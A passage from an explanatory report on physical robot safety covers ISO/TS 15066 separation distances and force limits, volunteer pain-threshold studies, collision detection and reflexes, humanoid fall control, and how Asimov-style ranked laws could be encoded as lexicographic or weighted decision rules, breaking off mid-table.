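- Sh is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes.
- Sr is the distance the robot covers while its control system reacts.
- Ss is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C, the intrusion distance, is how far a hand or other body part can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Zd is the uncertainty in the measured position of the person.
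- Zr is the uncertainty in the position of the robot.

If the person walks at a steady speed vh, the robot starts at speed vr, the reaction takes Tr seconds and steady braking takes Ts seconds, the moving terms are:

Sh = vh × (Tr + Ts)

Sr = vr × Tr

Ss = ½ × vr × Ts

The factor of one half appears because a robot that brakes steadily from vr to zero has an average speed of half vr.

In one example, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and a robot moves at 1.0 metre per second. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. The intrusion distance is 0.20 metres, and the two uncertainties total 0.06 metres. If the robot moved at half that speed and braked equally hard, its braking time would fall to 0.15 seconds.

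| Term (metres) | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Sh, person's movement | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Sr, robot's movement while reacting | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Ss, robot's movement while braking | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| C, intrusion distance | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Zd + Zr, uncertainties | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| S, total | 1.15 | 0.75 |

Slowing the robot reduces the required separation by 0.40 metres, 0.24 metres of which is because the person has less time to walk before the robot stops. Much of the benefit of a slow robot or good brakes comes from this reduction in time.

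Engineers assume that a person moves at 1.6 metres per second when they can't measure the person's speed. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) uses that figure for distances above half a metre and 2.0 metres per second for shorter ones. Somebody running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres before the faster robot stopped, so a gap of 1.15 metres would not be enough. Even a perfect robot can't rule out every collision because, as Zanella and colleagues point out, a person can run into a robot that is standing still.

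The intrusion distance, C, depends on how small an object the sensor can detect. For light-beam systems, Bricher and Müller give the rule C = 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size of the smallest object the sensor reliably detects and both values are in millimetres. The 0.20 metres in the example assumes a sensor that detects objects at least 39 millimetres across. A hand could slip between beams that far apart, and part of the arm could follow before the system detected it. If the sensor can detect objects as small as 14 millimetres, C is zero.

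The uncertainty terms let designers account for recognition errors, one of Murphy and Woods's objections to the First Law. If designers know how far off the robot's estimate of a person's position might be, they can add that distance to the gap. Bricher and Müller tested four deep-learning methods for finding people in camera images. Beyond about five metres, the errors could exceed half a metre, which would use up nearly half of the gap in the first example.

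Bricher and Müller left out the braking term because their robot slowed down, rather than stopping, when a person came near. The robot tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs there. The best method shortened the robot's work cycle by more than 15 percent compared with a commercial laser scanner. The trial involved one worker and one task, and Bricher and Müller stress that the system is not certified for use in a factory. Extra distance also cannot make up for a camera that sometimes fails to see a person at all.

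Most monitoring systems can't distinguish a person from a delivery cart, so the robot slows down for both. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose that robots keep a shorter distance from carts, because hitting one costs only money. They considered using a pressure-sensitive floor to tell people and carts apart by weight, but a heavily loaded worker standing on one foot can press as hard as one wheel of a light cart. Thermal cameras worked better and detected a person up to four metres away. The proposal puts human safety above equipment, as Asimov did, but it makes errors more serious, because a system that mistakes a person for a cart applies the shorter distance to that person.

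### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people as long as the contact stays below set limits. IBF Solutions distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot pushes a body part that can move away, from quasi-static contact, in which it clamps the body part against something. The limits cover both force, which matters most for broad surfaces such as the side of an arm, and pressure, which matters most for edges and tools.

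A programmer can't set a robot's impact force directly, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses joined by a spring that represents soft tissue. Let mR be the effective mass of the robot, mH that of the body part, k the stiffness of the tissue and v the speed of the robot relative to the person. Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit in four steps.

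1. The spring is at its tightest when both masses are moving at the same speed u. Momentum does not change, so mR × v = (mR + mH) × u.
2. By then, the masses have lost some kinetic energy. Subtracting the energy at speed u from the energy at the start gives a loss of ½μv², where μ = mR × mH / (mR + mH). Engineers call μ the reduced mass.
3. The spring has taken up this energy. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F² / 2k.
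4. Setting the two equal and solving for v gives the highest permitted speed, with F as the force limit:

v = F / √(μk)

ISO/TS 15066 allows a robot's effective mass to be estimated as the load plus half the mass of the moving parts. An arm with a 2-kilogram load and 16 kilograms of moving parts therefore counts as 10 kilograms. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the specification's values for the body. The last column shows the speeds that the formula gives for a 10-kilogram robot. The calculation uses twice the listed force because the specification allows about double for brief impacts. For the face, the calculation keeps the listed force as a precaution.

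| Body region | Force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Highest speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.36 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 150 | 30 | 3 | 1.14 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 | 0.78 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 50 | 75 | 0.66 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.63 |
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.14 |

The robot can move fastest near hands, even though hands are stiff and their force limit is fairly low, because a hand is light and the robot knocks it aside. The higher speed is allowed only if the hand is free to move. If the hand is lying on a workbench, the bench holds it in place and its effective mass becomes practically infinite. The reduced mass is then the full 10 kilograms, and the speed limit falls from 1.36 to 0.32 metres per second.

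The specification doesn't make clear how to treat a short, sharp blow to a trapped body part. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how readings of the specification affect risk assessments, sets out four interpretations of such a contact, so two competent integrators could arrive at different speeds for the same job. *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines* notes that the contact model is only guidance, which ISO placed in an informative annex.

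A lighter robot is allowed to move faster, and Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi try to get this benefit with control software that makes the arm respond to a push as if it had less mass. In simulations of two robots, this allowed higher speeds within the limits. In a real collision, the software would have to act very quickly. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports impact tests on volunteers in which the force peaked after about 30 to 40 thousandths of a second on average.

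### Pain as the measure of harm

The limits for each part of the body depend largely on experiments in which volunteers let a machine press or hit them until it began to hurt. Park, Han and colleagues explain in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (2019) why ISO/TS 15066 bases these limits on pain rather than injury. Accurate data on mild injuries don't exist, partly because injuring people to collect the data would be unethical. Pain also begins before injury does, so a robot that causes no pain should cause no injury.

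Researchers at the University of Mainz determined the specification's pressure limits by pressing slowly on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. The limits for impacts and for pinching by blunt surfaces had weaker support. They came from a literature survey and were always meant to be provisional, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022).

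Behrens and colleagues set out to replace them with measurements on 112 volunteers at 28 points on the body. They left out the neck muscle on medical advice. For pinching, an operator turned a crank that pushed a rod into the body at one millimetre per second until the volunteer pressed a switch. For impacts, a pendulum struck a little faster each time until the volunteer said "stop". Straps and vacuum cushions held the body part still. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they wouldn't tense before a blow. With a blunt surface, the impact limits were on average 1.8 times as high as the pinching limits. This roughly supports the specification's factor of two, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body.

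Park and colleagues tested 15 points on the bodies of 90 Korean men, using only slow pressing. They told the men to stop the machine when it hurt about half as much as the worst pain of shutting a toe in a door. The average pressure at which the men stopped it ranged from 65 newtons per square centimetre over a nerve in the arm to 196 on the back of the hand. Men under 30 stopped it at lower pressures than older men at every point. The researchers took 4,050 photographs of the skin afterwards and found only mild marks, and no one reported a mark lasting until the next day.

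Han and colleagues studied impacts on 37 men aged 19 to 32, on the upper arm and thigh only. They used a pendulum of about 13 kilograms with two metal heads, a rounded cylinder and a wedge, and left the body part free to move. Their results for impacts fall between the specification's limits and those of Behrens and colleagues:

| Source of the impact limit | Upper arm (N) | Thigh (N) |
|---|---|---|
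| ISO/TS 15066 | 300 | 440 |
| Han and colleagues, rounded cylinder | 272 | 311 |
| Han and colleagues, wedge | 168 | 255 |
| Behrens and colleagues, padded disc | 115 | 204 |

Han and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the contact conditions. Behrens's team strapped the body part down and struck it with a disc only 30 millimetres wide, which concentrates the force. The volunteers also differed. Han's group included no women, and women had lower thresholds than men at many points in the larger study. The two metal heads gave considerably different results even on the same men, so a single force limit for the upper arm can't be right for every robot.

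The slow-pressing studies disagree as well. For the abdomen, the Mainz team's 90th-percentile figure was 335 newtons per square centimetre. Park's team found 122, and Behrens and colleagues found 49 in a control group tested the same way, though that figure is rough because the group had only 11 people. Behrens and colleagues also found an inconsistency in the Mainz data. With that instrument, a pressure of 335 on soft tissue should correspond to a force of roughly 335 newtons, but the Mainz researchers had reported 36.

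Both impact studies set their limits at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, as the specification does for its pressure limits, so three quarters of people begin to feel pain at or below the limit. Behrens and colleagues say the specification aims to keep contact from exceeding the onset of pain, but the limits would have to be considerably lower to achieve this for nearly everyone.

Lower limits would also mean slower robots. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising and swelling begin at about three times the force at which pain begins, and they want a debate about whether pain is too strict a standard. An earlier study by Han's group, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022), found that pain began below the specification's limits, but the most that volunteers could bear was above them. Only a few of the volunteers who reached that maximum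 were bruised, and their bruises were minor. So the existing limits seem to permit some pain while preventing most injuries, at least in healthy adults.

### Service robots, European law and accidents

The volunteers in these studies were healthy and of working age, so the results may not apply to a frail patient or a small child. A care robot in somebody's home falls under ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for personal care robots, rather than ISO 10218. ISO 13482 covers mobile servant robots, devices that physically assist a person's movement, and machines that carry people. ISO later began revising it to cover service robots more broadly.

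These standards are not laws, but they have legal effects in the European Union. On 7 September 2026 the European Commission listed the new ISO 10218 as a harmonised standard under the Machinery Directive. A manufacturer who follows it can now presume that a machine meets the directive's safety requirements that the standard covers. IBF Solutions notes that a copyright dispute over standards had put this listing in doubt.

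The Machinery Regulation is due to replace the directive on 20 January 2027, four and a half months after the listing. It will apply directly in every member state, whereas each state had to write the directive into its own law. Manufacturers will have to consider the psychological stress of working with a machine as well as the risk of contact. Machines whose behaviour changes as they learn must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. The September listing refers to the directive, so it does not by itself settle which standards will count under the regulation.

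Figures on accidents are sparse. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health searched the national records of fatal injuries at work and found 41 deaths involving robots between 1992 and 2017. Most involved fixed robots, which typically struck the worker while moving under their own power, often during maintenance. That averages fewer than two deaths a year, but a rate can't be calculated without knowing how many people worked near robots and for how long. The count is also of little use for judging collaborative applications, which were rare for most of that period. Park and colleagues name clamping and squeezing as the most common injuries that industrial robots cause.

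All of these rules are hard to apply during maintenance. A technician repairing a robot behind the fence may have switched off the sensors that would normally stop it. The integrator can allow for this in the risk assessment, but the technician's safety still depends heavily on procedures, such as locking the power off before starting work.

### The standards and the First Law

Like Murphy and Woods's first replacement law, the standards apply to the people who build and install robots. They also replace "harm" with measurable quantities. To set their robot's speed, Bricher and Müller drove it into a force gauge ten times at each of five speeds and compared the readings with the limits for each part of the body. An inspector could repeat this test, but could not check compliance with the First Law in the same way. Still, the disagreements over pain show that a precise limit may be the wrong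 one.

ISO 10218 contains no general duty to rescue anyone. If a cleaner starts to fall off a ladder beside a robot arm, the arm has to avoid hitting him but doesn't have to catch him. This prevents the endless interference that the inaction clause would cause, but it also means that a robot can be safe without being useful. Zanella and colleagues observe that an engineer could meet the standards trivially by leaving the robot switched off.

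In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", a robot without the inaction clause could drop a weight over a person and then choose not to catch it. Leaving the clause out of workplace rules does not create this loophole, because a falling load is itself a hazard that the integrator has to deal with, whatever the robot might do next. Stopping can also be the wrong response, because an arm that halts while pinning somebody's hand to a bench may keep pressing. The integrator therefore has to plan how a co-worker will free the hand.

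The standards also address whose orders count, which the Second Law left open. Anyone can press the emergency stop, but fewer people can choose how the robot operates. ANSI describes restricting this choice with a key-locked mode selector or an access code.

The rules on protecting people contain nothing like Asimov's Third Law, which requires a robot to protect itself. Even if a manufacturer builds in self-protection, the robot must still stop when a stop is triggered. For example, an arm moving at full speed must make a category 0 stop even though this can wear out its brakes and strain its gears.

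## Does a robot that protects itself also protect the people near it?

A robot that protects itself often protects the people near it too, because the same crash can damage the robot and injure a person. A delivery robot that brakes before it hits a wall will also brake before it hits a person, provided its sensors detect both. But engineers set most self-protection functions according to what the machine can withstand, and people can withstand much less. A robot can also injure someone while protecting itself, for example by swinging its arm away from one worker and into another.

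### Limits that protect the machine

Guarded motion, which Murphy and Woods found missing from bomb-disposal robots, is software that slows or blocks a movement if the sensors show that it would lead to a collision or a fall. Distance sensors look for obstacles and drops, and a tilt sensor measures how far the robot is leaning. A robot that moves at speed v and brakes at rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If the nearest obstacle is a distance d away, the software therefore caps the speed at

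v = √(2ad).

With braking of 1 metre per second squared and half a metre of clear floor, guarded motion caps the robot's speed at 1 metre per second, even if the operator asks for more. The calculation is the same for a wall and for a person, so it protects both the robot and the people around it. But guarded motion can also stop a robot in the wrong place, such as in front of a fallen cupboard, where it may block the only way out of a room.

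Joint and load limits rely on sensors inside the robot. An encoder measures the angle of each joint, and the controller stops the joint before it reaches the end of its travel. The controller also measures torque, or turning force, and cuts back the motor before the gears are overloaded. This limits how hard the robot can push, but the limit is usually too high to protect people. A joint rated for 100 newton-metres can press with 200 newtons at the end of a half-metre arm, while the contact limit for a person's chest is 140 newtons. An overload limit can keep a robot from lifting something it would later drop, but it may cause an accident if it activates when the load is already above somebody's head.

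To avoid self-collision, the controller uses the joint angles to calculate how close the robot's parts are to each other, and it slows or reroutes any movement that would bring them too close. Two metal parts that stop one centimetre apart don't touch, but they would crush a hand between them. The controller's model contains only the robot, so this function doesn't protect people unless the designer widens the gaps for them.

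A robot's controller measures the temperature of its motors, or estimates it from the electric current, and reduces a motor's power as it gets too hot, eventually shutting it off. The battery's electronics monitor voltage, current and temperature, and disconnect the cells before they overheat or run too low. Both protect people from burns and fire as well as protecting the machine. But a motor without power may no longer hold anything up. This hardly matters for the wheel of a vacuum cleaner, but a humanoid could fall if its knee lost power, and a robot lifting a patient could drop them if its shoulder did. A designer can avoid most of these accidents by making the robot put down its load, or sit down, while it still has power in reserve.

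### Detecting a collision without touch sensors

A robot arm can detect a collision without touch sensors. Its controller uses the measured motor torques and a model of the arm to calculate how the arm's momentum should be changing. If the momentum changes differently, something outside the robot is pushing on it. *A Modal-Space Formulation for Momentum Observer Contact Estimation* (2025) credits this method, called the momentum observer, to a 2003 paper by De Luca and Mattone. Sami Haddadin later worked with De Luca on how robots should react to collisions detected this way.

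The reasoning is easiest to follow for a single joint. Let q̇ be the joint's speed and M(q) its inertia, which depends on the arm's pose q. The momentum is

p = M(q) × q̇.

The motor torque τ changes the momentum, as do the known loads β, which include gravity and friction, and any outside torque τext:

ṗ = τ − β + τext.

The controller could solve this for τext directly, but it would have to know the joint's acceleration, which is hard to measure cleanly. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025), which applies the method to legged robots, points out that working with momentum avoids this. The observer adds up the expected changes since the start and compares the total with the actual momentum:

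r(t) = K × [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τ − β + r) ds ].

The result r, called the residual, is an estimate of the outside torque, and K is a gain that the engineer chooses. The residual also appears inside the integral because otherwise it would keep growing for as long as the push lasted. Differentiating both sides and substituting for ṗ gives

ṙ = K × (τext − r).

So r moves towards the true outside torque, quickly at first and then more slowly. *Collision Isolation and Identification Using Proprioceptive Sensing for Parallel Robots* (2023) derives the same relation for parallel robots, in which several legs carry one moving platform. For an arm with several joints, each symbol stands for a list or table of values, but the equation keeps the same form.

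The residual would be zero whenever the arm moved freely only if the model were perfect. *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (2022) notes that no model is, so the robot reacts only when the residual passes a threshold. Suppose K is 50 per second and the threshold is 5 newton-metres. A sudden push of 10 newton-metres passes the threshold after 14 milliseconds and a push of 6 after 36 milliseconds, but a push of 4 never does. Those 4 newton-metres correspond to a harmless force of 8 newtons half a metre from the joint, but to 80 newtons five centimetres from it, which is more than the limit for the face. Lowering the threshold would catch this contact, but the robot would also react more often to errors in its own model.

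The residuals also show roughly where the collision happened. A push on the forearm affects the joints between the forearm and the base, but not the wrist. *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018) uses this pattern to find which part of the arm was hit. A robot plugging in a cable is supposed to touch something, so its controller first has to subtract the expected force at the tool.

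Robots can be slow to detect a collision. *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015) describes tests with Trikey, a wheeled robot that detects collisions through the torque on its wheels. Trikey drove into a 13.62-kilogram dummy at 0.22 metres per second and took 105 milliseconds to register the collision, long enough to travel 23 millimetres at that speed. The impacts in Han and colleagues' tests peaked within about 40 milliseconds on average, so a robot this slow to detect a collision could stop pushing afterwards but couldn't reduce the peak.

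Touch sensors can shorten the delay. In an experiment in *ReflexArc* (2026), a humanoid swung its arm down onto a box fitted with a force sensor. When the signal from the robot's skin triggered the reflex immediately, the first peak of force was 14.25 newtons. With a delay of 20 milliseconds, roughly the time the signal would need to pass through the robot's main control program, the peak rose to 21.64 newtons. The arm and the box push on each other equally hard, so a faster reflex reduces the force on both.

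### Stopping, yielding or retreating

The momentum observer can't distinguish a collision with a person from a collision with a shelf. Its warning may or may not help the person, depending on what the robot does next.

A robot arm packing boxes might come down on a worker's wrist and press it against a conveyor. Stopping the arm would leave the wrist trapped, and a colleague might not be able to push the arm away if its brakes had locked.

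If the arm yields, its motors support only its own weight and that of its load, so the worker can push it off. Engineers call this gravity compensation. It depends on the controller having the correct weight for the load. If the load is 3 kilograms heavier than the controller's figure, the arm will sink onto the worker's wrist with a force of about 30 newtons.

Retreating frees the wrist without any effort from the worker. But if a colleague has just leaned in behind the arm to clear a jam, the retreating arm will hit them. Going back along the path it just took is safer than moving in a new direction, because that path was clear a moment earlier. Freeing a wrist takes only a few centimetres of movement. A short retreat, after which the arm yields, would probably work better in this accident than a long swing.

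Retreating can also trap a person more tightly. On a parallel robot, two legs can close on a hand like scissors, and moving the platform away from the hand may close them further. *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) therefore considers reactions to clamping as well as to ordinary collisions, using the same observer to estimate the forces.

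Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026), in *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, compared different ways of retreating. They covered an industrial arm with ten pressure-sensitive pads and programmed three reflexes:

- A uniform reflex turns four joints by fixed amounts, wherever someone touches the arm.
- A reflex modelled on human withdrawal varies with the place and strength of the touch.
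- A direct reflex moves the touched pad straight away from the contact.

Fifteen people tried all three. They rated the uniform reflex best for feeling safe, and the direct one as the most appropriate response to a touch. Babayeva and colleagues conclude that people want a robot's movements to be predictable. That could make people safer as well as calmer, since they can keep out of the way of a movement they expect. But the uniform reflex turns the elbow by 73 degrees regardless of whether anyone is in the way, and that moves the end of a 0.6-metre forearm by about 0.7 metres.

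### What "pain" means for a robot

Babayeva and colleagues recall that Karel Čapek connected pain with self-protection in *R.U.R.* The robots in the play feel almost no pain and fail to protect themselves from damage, so the character Dr. Gall makes them sensitive to pain.

Kuehn and Haddadin (2016) proposed a version for real robots in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*. They argued that researchers had worked hard on human safety around robots but had done little to keep the robots safe. Their "artificial Robot Nervous System" is a program that turns a contact into signals like those of human nerves, and then into a movement. They distinguish the nerve signals that can lead to pain in people from the emotional experience of pain, and model only the signals. By robot "pain", they mean an interpretation of these signals that takes the context into account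 and does not require the robot to feel anything.

The signals come from a model of skin 20 millimetres thick, with artificial nerve cells in three layers. When an object presses into the skin, the program calculates how many cells the object stimulates. A stimulated cell fires, rests briefly and fires again if the pressure continues. The cells are packed slightly more densely in the deeper layers, so the signal grows faster as the object sinks in. The program also calculates signals for the speed, pressure and repetition of the contact. Kuehn and Haddadin mounted a touch sensor on the end of a real arm for tests.

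The program sorts each contact into one of four classes, which determine the reaction:

- No pain: the robot carries on with its task and corrects any displacement.
- Light pain: it retreats smoothly and returns when the contact is over.
- Moderate pain: it retreats faster and further, and may then return.
- Severe pain: it stops resisting and switches to gravity compensation, with some damping to absorb energy.

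These classes measure danger to the robot, which can differ from danger to a person. If someone's shoulder touches the arm too gently to damage it, the contact counts as no pain, so the arm pushes back towards its intended position. A soft shoulder also spreads the force over a wide area, which keeps the pressure on the robot's skin low even if the person is already uncomfortable. Conversely, a hard tool scraping along the arm could make it jump back when nobody was in danger, and the jump might hit someone.

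Babayeva and colleagues' robot reflexes have a similar limitation. The arm does not react until the pressure in a pad rises by 6 hectopascals, and the calculated "pain" reaches its maximum at 20. The researchers found these values by trial on their own robot and its skin, and they say the levels do not correspond directly to human pain thresholds. To protect people, an engineer would have to base the thresholds on the contact limits for the human body.

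IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots to Feel and React to Pain* comments that even Asimov would agree robots should avoid hurting themselves. In Kuehn and Haddadin's system, the reaction to severe pain is also the gentlest for people. The robot becomes passive to avoid further damage, so anyone can push it away.

### When a humanoid falls

Becoming passive does not make a robot safe if it has to balance. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, set up a study group to find out what standards humanoids would need. The group's report, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather, Keller et al., 2025), points out that a humanoid may be unsafe even with its power off and all its joints braked, because it can still tip over in a locked pose. The report warns that a falling humanoid could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person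 underneath it.

The humanoids in their market survey are on average 163 centimetres tall and weigh 66 kilograms. For a rough idea of how hard one could hit someone, treat it as a uniform rod of mass m and height h that topples about its feet. Its centre drops by h/2, which releases the energy mgh/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A rod turning about one end at the rate ω has the energy mh²ω²/6. Setting the two equal gives ω² = 3g/h, so the top of the rod reaches the floor at a speed of

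v = ωh = √(3gh).

For the average humanoid, this is 6.9 metres per second, and the energy is about 530 joules. By comparison, the contact limits allow a 10-kilogram robot arm to hit a person's chest at 0.63 metres per second. A real humanoid bends as it falls and would hit a standing person before reaching full speed, but the gap is still very large.

Staying upright therefore protects people as well as the machine, and an emergency stop that cuts the power could injure someone by making the robot fall. But keeping its balance can also be dangerous, because a humanoid that is pushed may throw out an arm or take a quick step and hit someone nearby. Safety standards commonly require that a stop introduce no new hazards. Prather and Keller's group notes that a walking humanoid may have to keep moving before it can stop safely.

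If the robot can't recover its balance, it may still be able to control where it falls. In 2009 Seung-kook Yun, Ambarish Goswami and Yoshiaki Sakagami proposed a way to steer a falling humanoid away from people. A toppling robot pivots about an edge or corner of the area covered by its feet. It can change the direction of the fall by taking a step as it begins to topple, which moves that edge. It can also move its limbs to redistribute its weight. Yun and his colleagues demonstrated the idea in simulation.

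Yun and Goswami also worked on limiting damage to the robot. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Yun and Goswami's 2014 "tripod fall" among methods that cushion a fall with the hands. Protecting the robot and protecting people can require conflicting movements. Suppose a humanoid is tipping towards a child on an open floor, with a heavy table to its left. Falling forwards onto its arms would damage the robot least, but to miss the child it might have to fall against the table and break its head.

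### Learning to fall

Recent systems that learn how to fall mostly aim to protect the robot. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why a robot shouldn't simply copy how people fall. People protect the head and neck first and may sacrifice an arm, which can heal. A robot's rigid parts don't heal, and a single broken wrist or knee can put it out of service.

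Meng and colleagues' SafeFall has two neural networks. One monitors the robot's tilt and joint movements and predicts when it can no longer avoid falling. The other then takes over from the walking program. The researchers trained this second network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out movements in simulation and receives a score for each attempt. Hard impacts and overloaded joints lowered the score. An impact on the head or hands counted twice as much as one on the torso, thighs or elbows, and 1,000 times as much as one on the shins or shoulders.

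The researchers compared SafeFall with a robot that kept trying to walk and with one whose motors only damped its movements. The table gives averages from more than 5,000 simulated falls, except the last row, which gives the rate of impacts on protected parts.

| Measure | Keeps walking | Damping only | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak contact force (N) | 4,036 | 3,138 | 1,279 |
| Peak joint torque (N·m) | 613 | 304 | 132 |
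| Impacts on protected parts such as head and hands | 99% | 56% | 0.7% |

The researchers also tested SafeFall on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1, by pushing it, tripping it while it ran and making it step off a 30-centimetre platform. The peak impulse (force multiplied by time) over 100 milliseconds was 286.1 newton-seconds with SafeFall and 367.1 with damping only, a reduction of 22.1 percent. The researchers highlight a much larger reduction of 68.3 percent in contact force, but that figure comes from simulation and compares SafeFall with a robot that kept trying to walk. Spreading an impact over a longer time also reduces the peak force more than the impulse.

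The score doesn't account for people, and the networks have no camera or distance sensor to detect them. In most simulated falls, the robot learned to pull in its legs and lower its hips. This probably helps bystanders too, because the robot doesn't topple at full length. It also learned to extend its arms, and sometimes to turn its waist by 180 degrees. These movements protect its head and hands but could hit someone beside it.

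SafeFall predicts a fall about 0.41 seconds before impact. Even someone who immediately started walking away at 1.6 metres per second would cover only 0.66 metres in that time, less than half the height of an average humanoid. The robot has time to rearrange its limbs, but people nearby have little chance to escape. A version that gave 0.70 seconds' warning raised the false alarm rate from 0.06 to 0.16 percent of stable moments.

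False alarms matter because they make a steady robot drop to the floor. The network makes 50 predictions a second, so a false alarm rate of 0.06 percent would mean one every 33 seconds if they were evenly spread. They probably cluster when the robot is staggering, since the test data came from disturbed walking. The real robot had no false alarms in the pushing tests, but a hospital would need evidence from many hours of normal work before it let such a robot walk among patients. SafeFall is reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground, so it doesn't cover falls on stairs, where someone may be standing below.

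Padding can protect people even when the robot doesn't detect them. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes a humanoid with soft protectors and learned movements that bring the padded parts to the ground first when it falls. The robot fell repeatedly without structural damage. The same padding could soften a blow to a person, but only if a padded part hit them. Almost all the humanoids in the IEEE group's market survey had hard outer surfaces of metal, carbon fibre or plastic.

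### Standards for robots that balance

The IEEE group found that stability was the main obstacle to using humanoids near people. Most robot standards assume a fixed base or one that stays upright by itself. They also grade safety functions by failures per hour, which suits a broken sensor better than a loss of balance. A humanoid can fall even when every part is working, because the floor is slippery or a push is too hard. So the group wants tests that measure how often a robot keeps its balance in set conditions, such as while carrying a load or after a push.

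The group also illustrates how speed and separation monitoring might work for a humanoid. When someone comes closer than the robot's height, the robot would stand nearly still with both feet on the ground, in a pose from which it would fall away from the person if the power failed. A test could check whether it falls in the chosen direction. If there were people on both sides, though, the robot would have no safe direction to fall.

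The group says that nobody yet knows what contact limits would suit a humanoid that relies on power and force limiting. An emergency stop also needs careful placement. A button on the robot's body moves with the robot, but someone may have to reach towards a falling machine to press it.

In a survey that drew fifty responses, the group asked experts and laypeople how a robot should balance risks to itself against risks to people. Respondents commonly put human safety above everything else. The group adds that a user could specify which objects the robot should protect even if doing so damages the robot. This resembles the order of Asimov's laws, except that the priority given to the robot's own safety would depend on the job.

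ISO is writing the first dedicated safety standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so publication would be due around mid-2028. By June 2026 ISO had sent out a committee draft for review, with wider voting still to come. A parallel European project began on 9 January 2026, according to *prEN ISO 25785-1*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

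The draft covers legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced, in workplaces that exclude or restrict public access. It leaves out household, medical and military robots, and robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A planned Part 2 will cover installing the robots for particular jobs. For robots outside industry, a revision of ISO 13482, which covers service robots, was in ISO's approval phase in June 2026.

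Research may not supply everything these standards need. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published from 2021 to 2025 and found that most focused on physical safety and paid less attention to standards, cybersecurity and social effects. Even within physical safety, a low impact force on the robot does not show that a bystander would be safe.

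### Where the two kinds of protection agree and conflict

The same function can help or harm people depending on where they are and what the robot is holding, so the table classifies situations rather than functions.

| Situation | Effect on the robot | Effect on people | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mobile robot brakes before an obstacle | Avoids a crash | Avoids hitting anyone its sensors detect | Agree |
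| A fast reflex softens an arm's impact | Reduces the load on the arm | Reduces the force on the person | Agree |
| A battery disconnects before it overheats, with the robot at rest | Prevents damage | Prevents burns and fire | Agree |
| A humanoid keeps its balance without hitting anyone | Avoids a fall | Avoids falling on someone | Agree |
| An arm retreats from a contact while someone stands behind it | Escapes the contact | May hit the second person | Conflict |
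| An overheated motor shuts off while holding a load overhead | Saves the motor | May drop the load on someone | Conflict |
| A humanoid falls towards a child to protect its head | Reduces damage | May crush the child | Conflict |
| An arm makes an emergency stop at full speed | Wears the brakes and strains the gears | May prevent an injury | Conflict |
| A joint stops before the end of its travel, with nobody nearby | Avoids mechanical damage | No effect | Independent |
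| An arm keeps its own parts one centimetre apart | Avoids self-collision | Does not protect a hand in the gap | Independent |

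## Can ranked laws be programmed into a robot's controller?

When protecting the robot and protecting people call for different movements, the controller needs a rule for choosing between them. A programmer can write Asimov's ranking into such a rule in a few lines. Supplying the numbers the rule compares is harder, because they must measure how much each possible action would hurt people, depart from orders or damage the robot.

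### Ranking and weighting

Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot to take a blood sample to another building at once. The robot can drive through a busy lobby, with a very small chance of bumping into someone. It can drive round the outside in heavy rain, which will probably ruin its electronics. Or it can disobey the order by waiting until the lobby empties. A programmer scores each action's expected loss under each law from 0 to 10.

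A controller that ranks the laws strictly first compares the possible actions by human harm alone and keeps only those that cause the least. It then compares the remaining actions by disobedience, and uses damage to the robot only to break any ties that are left. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

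A weighted sum multiplies each loss by a weight and adds up the results, and the robot takes the action with the lowest total. With weights of 1,000, 10 and 1, the total is

L = 1,000 × harm + 10 × disobedience + damage.

| Action | Human harm | Disobedience | Robot damage | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
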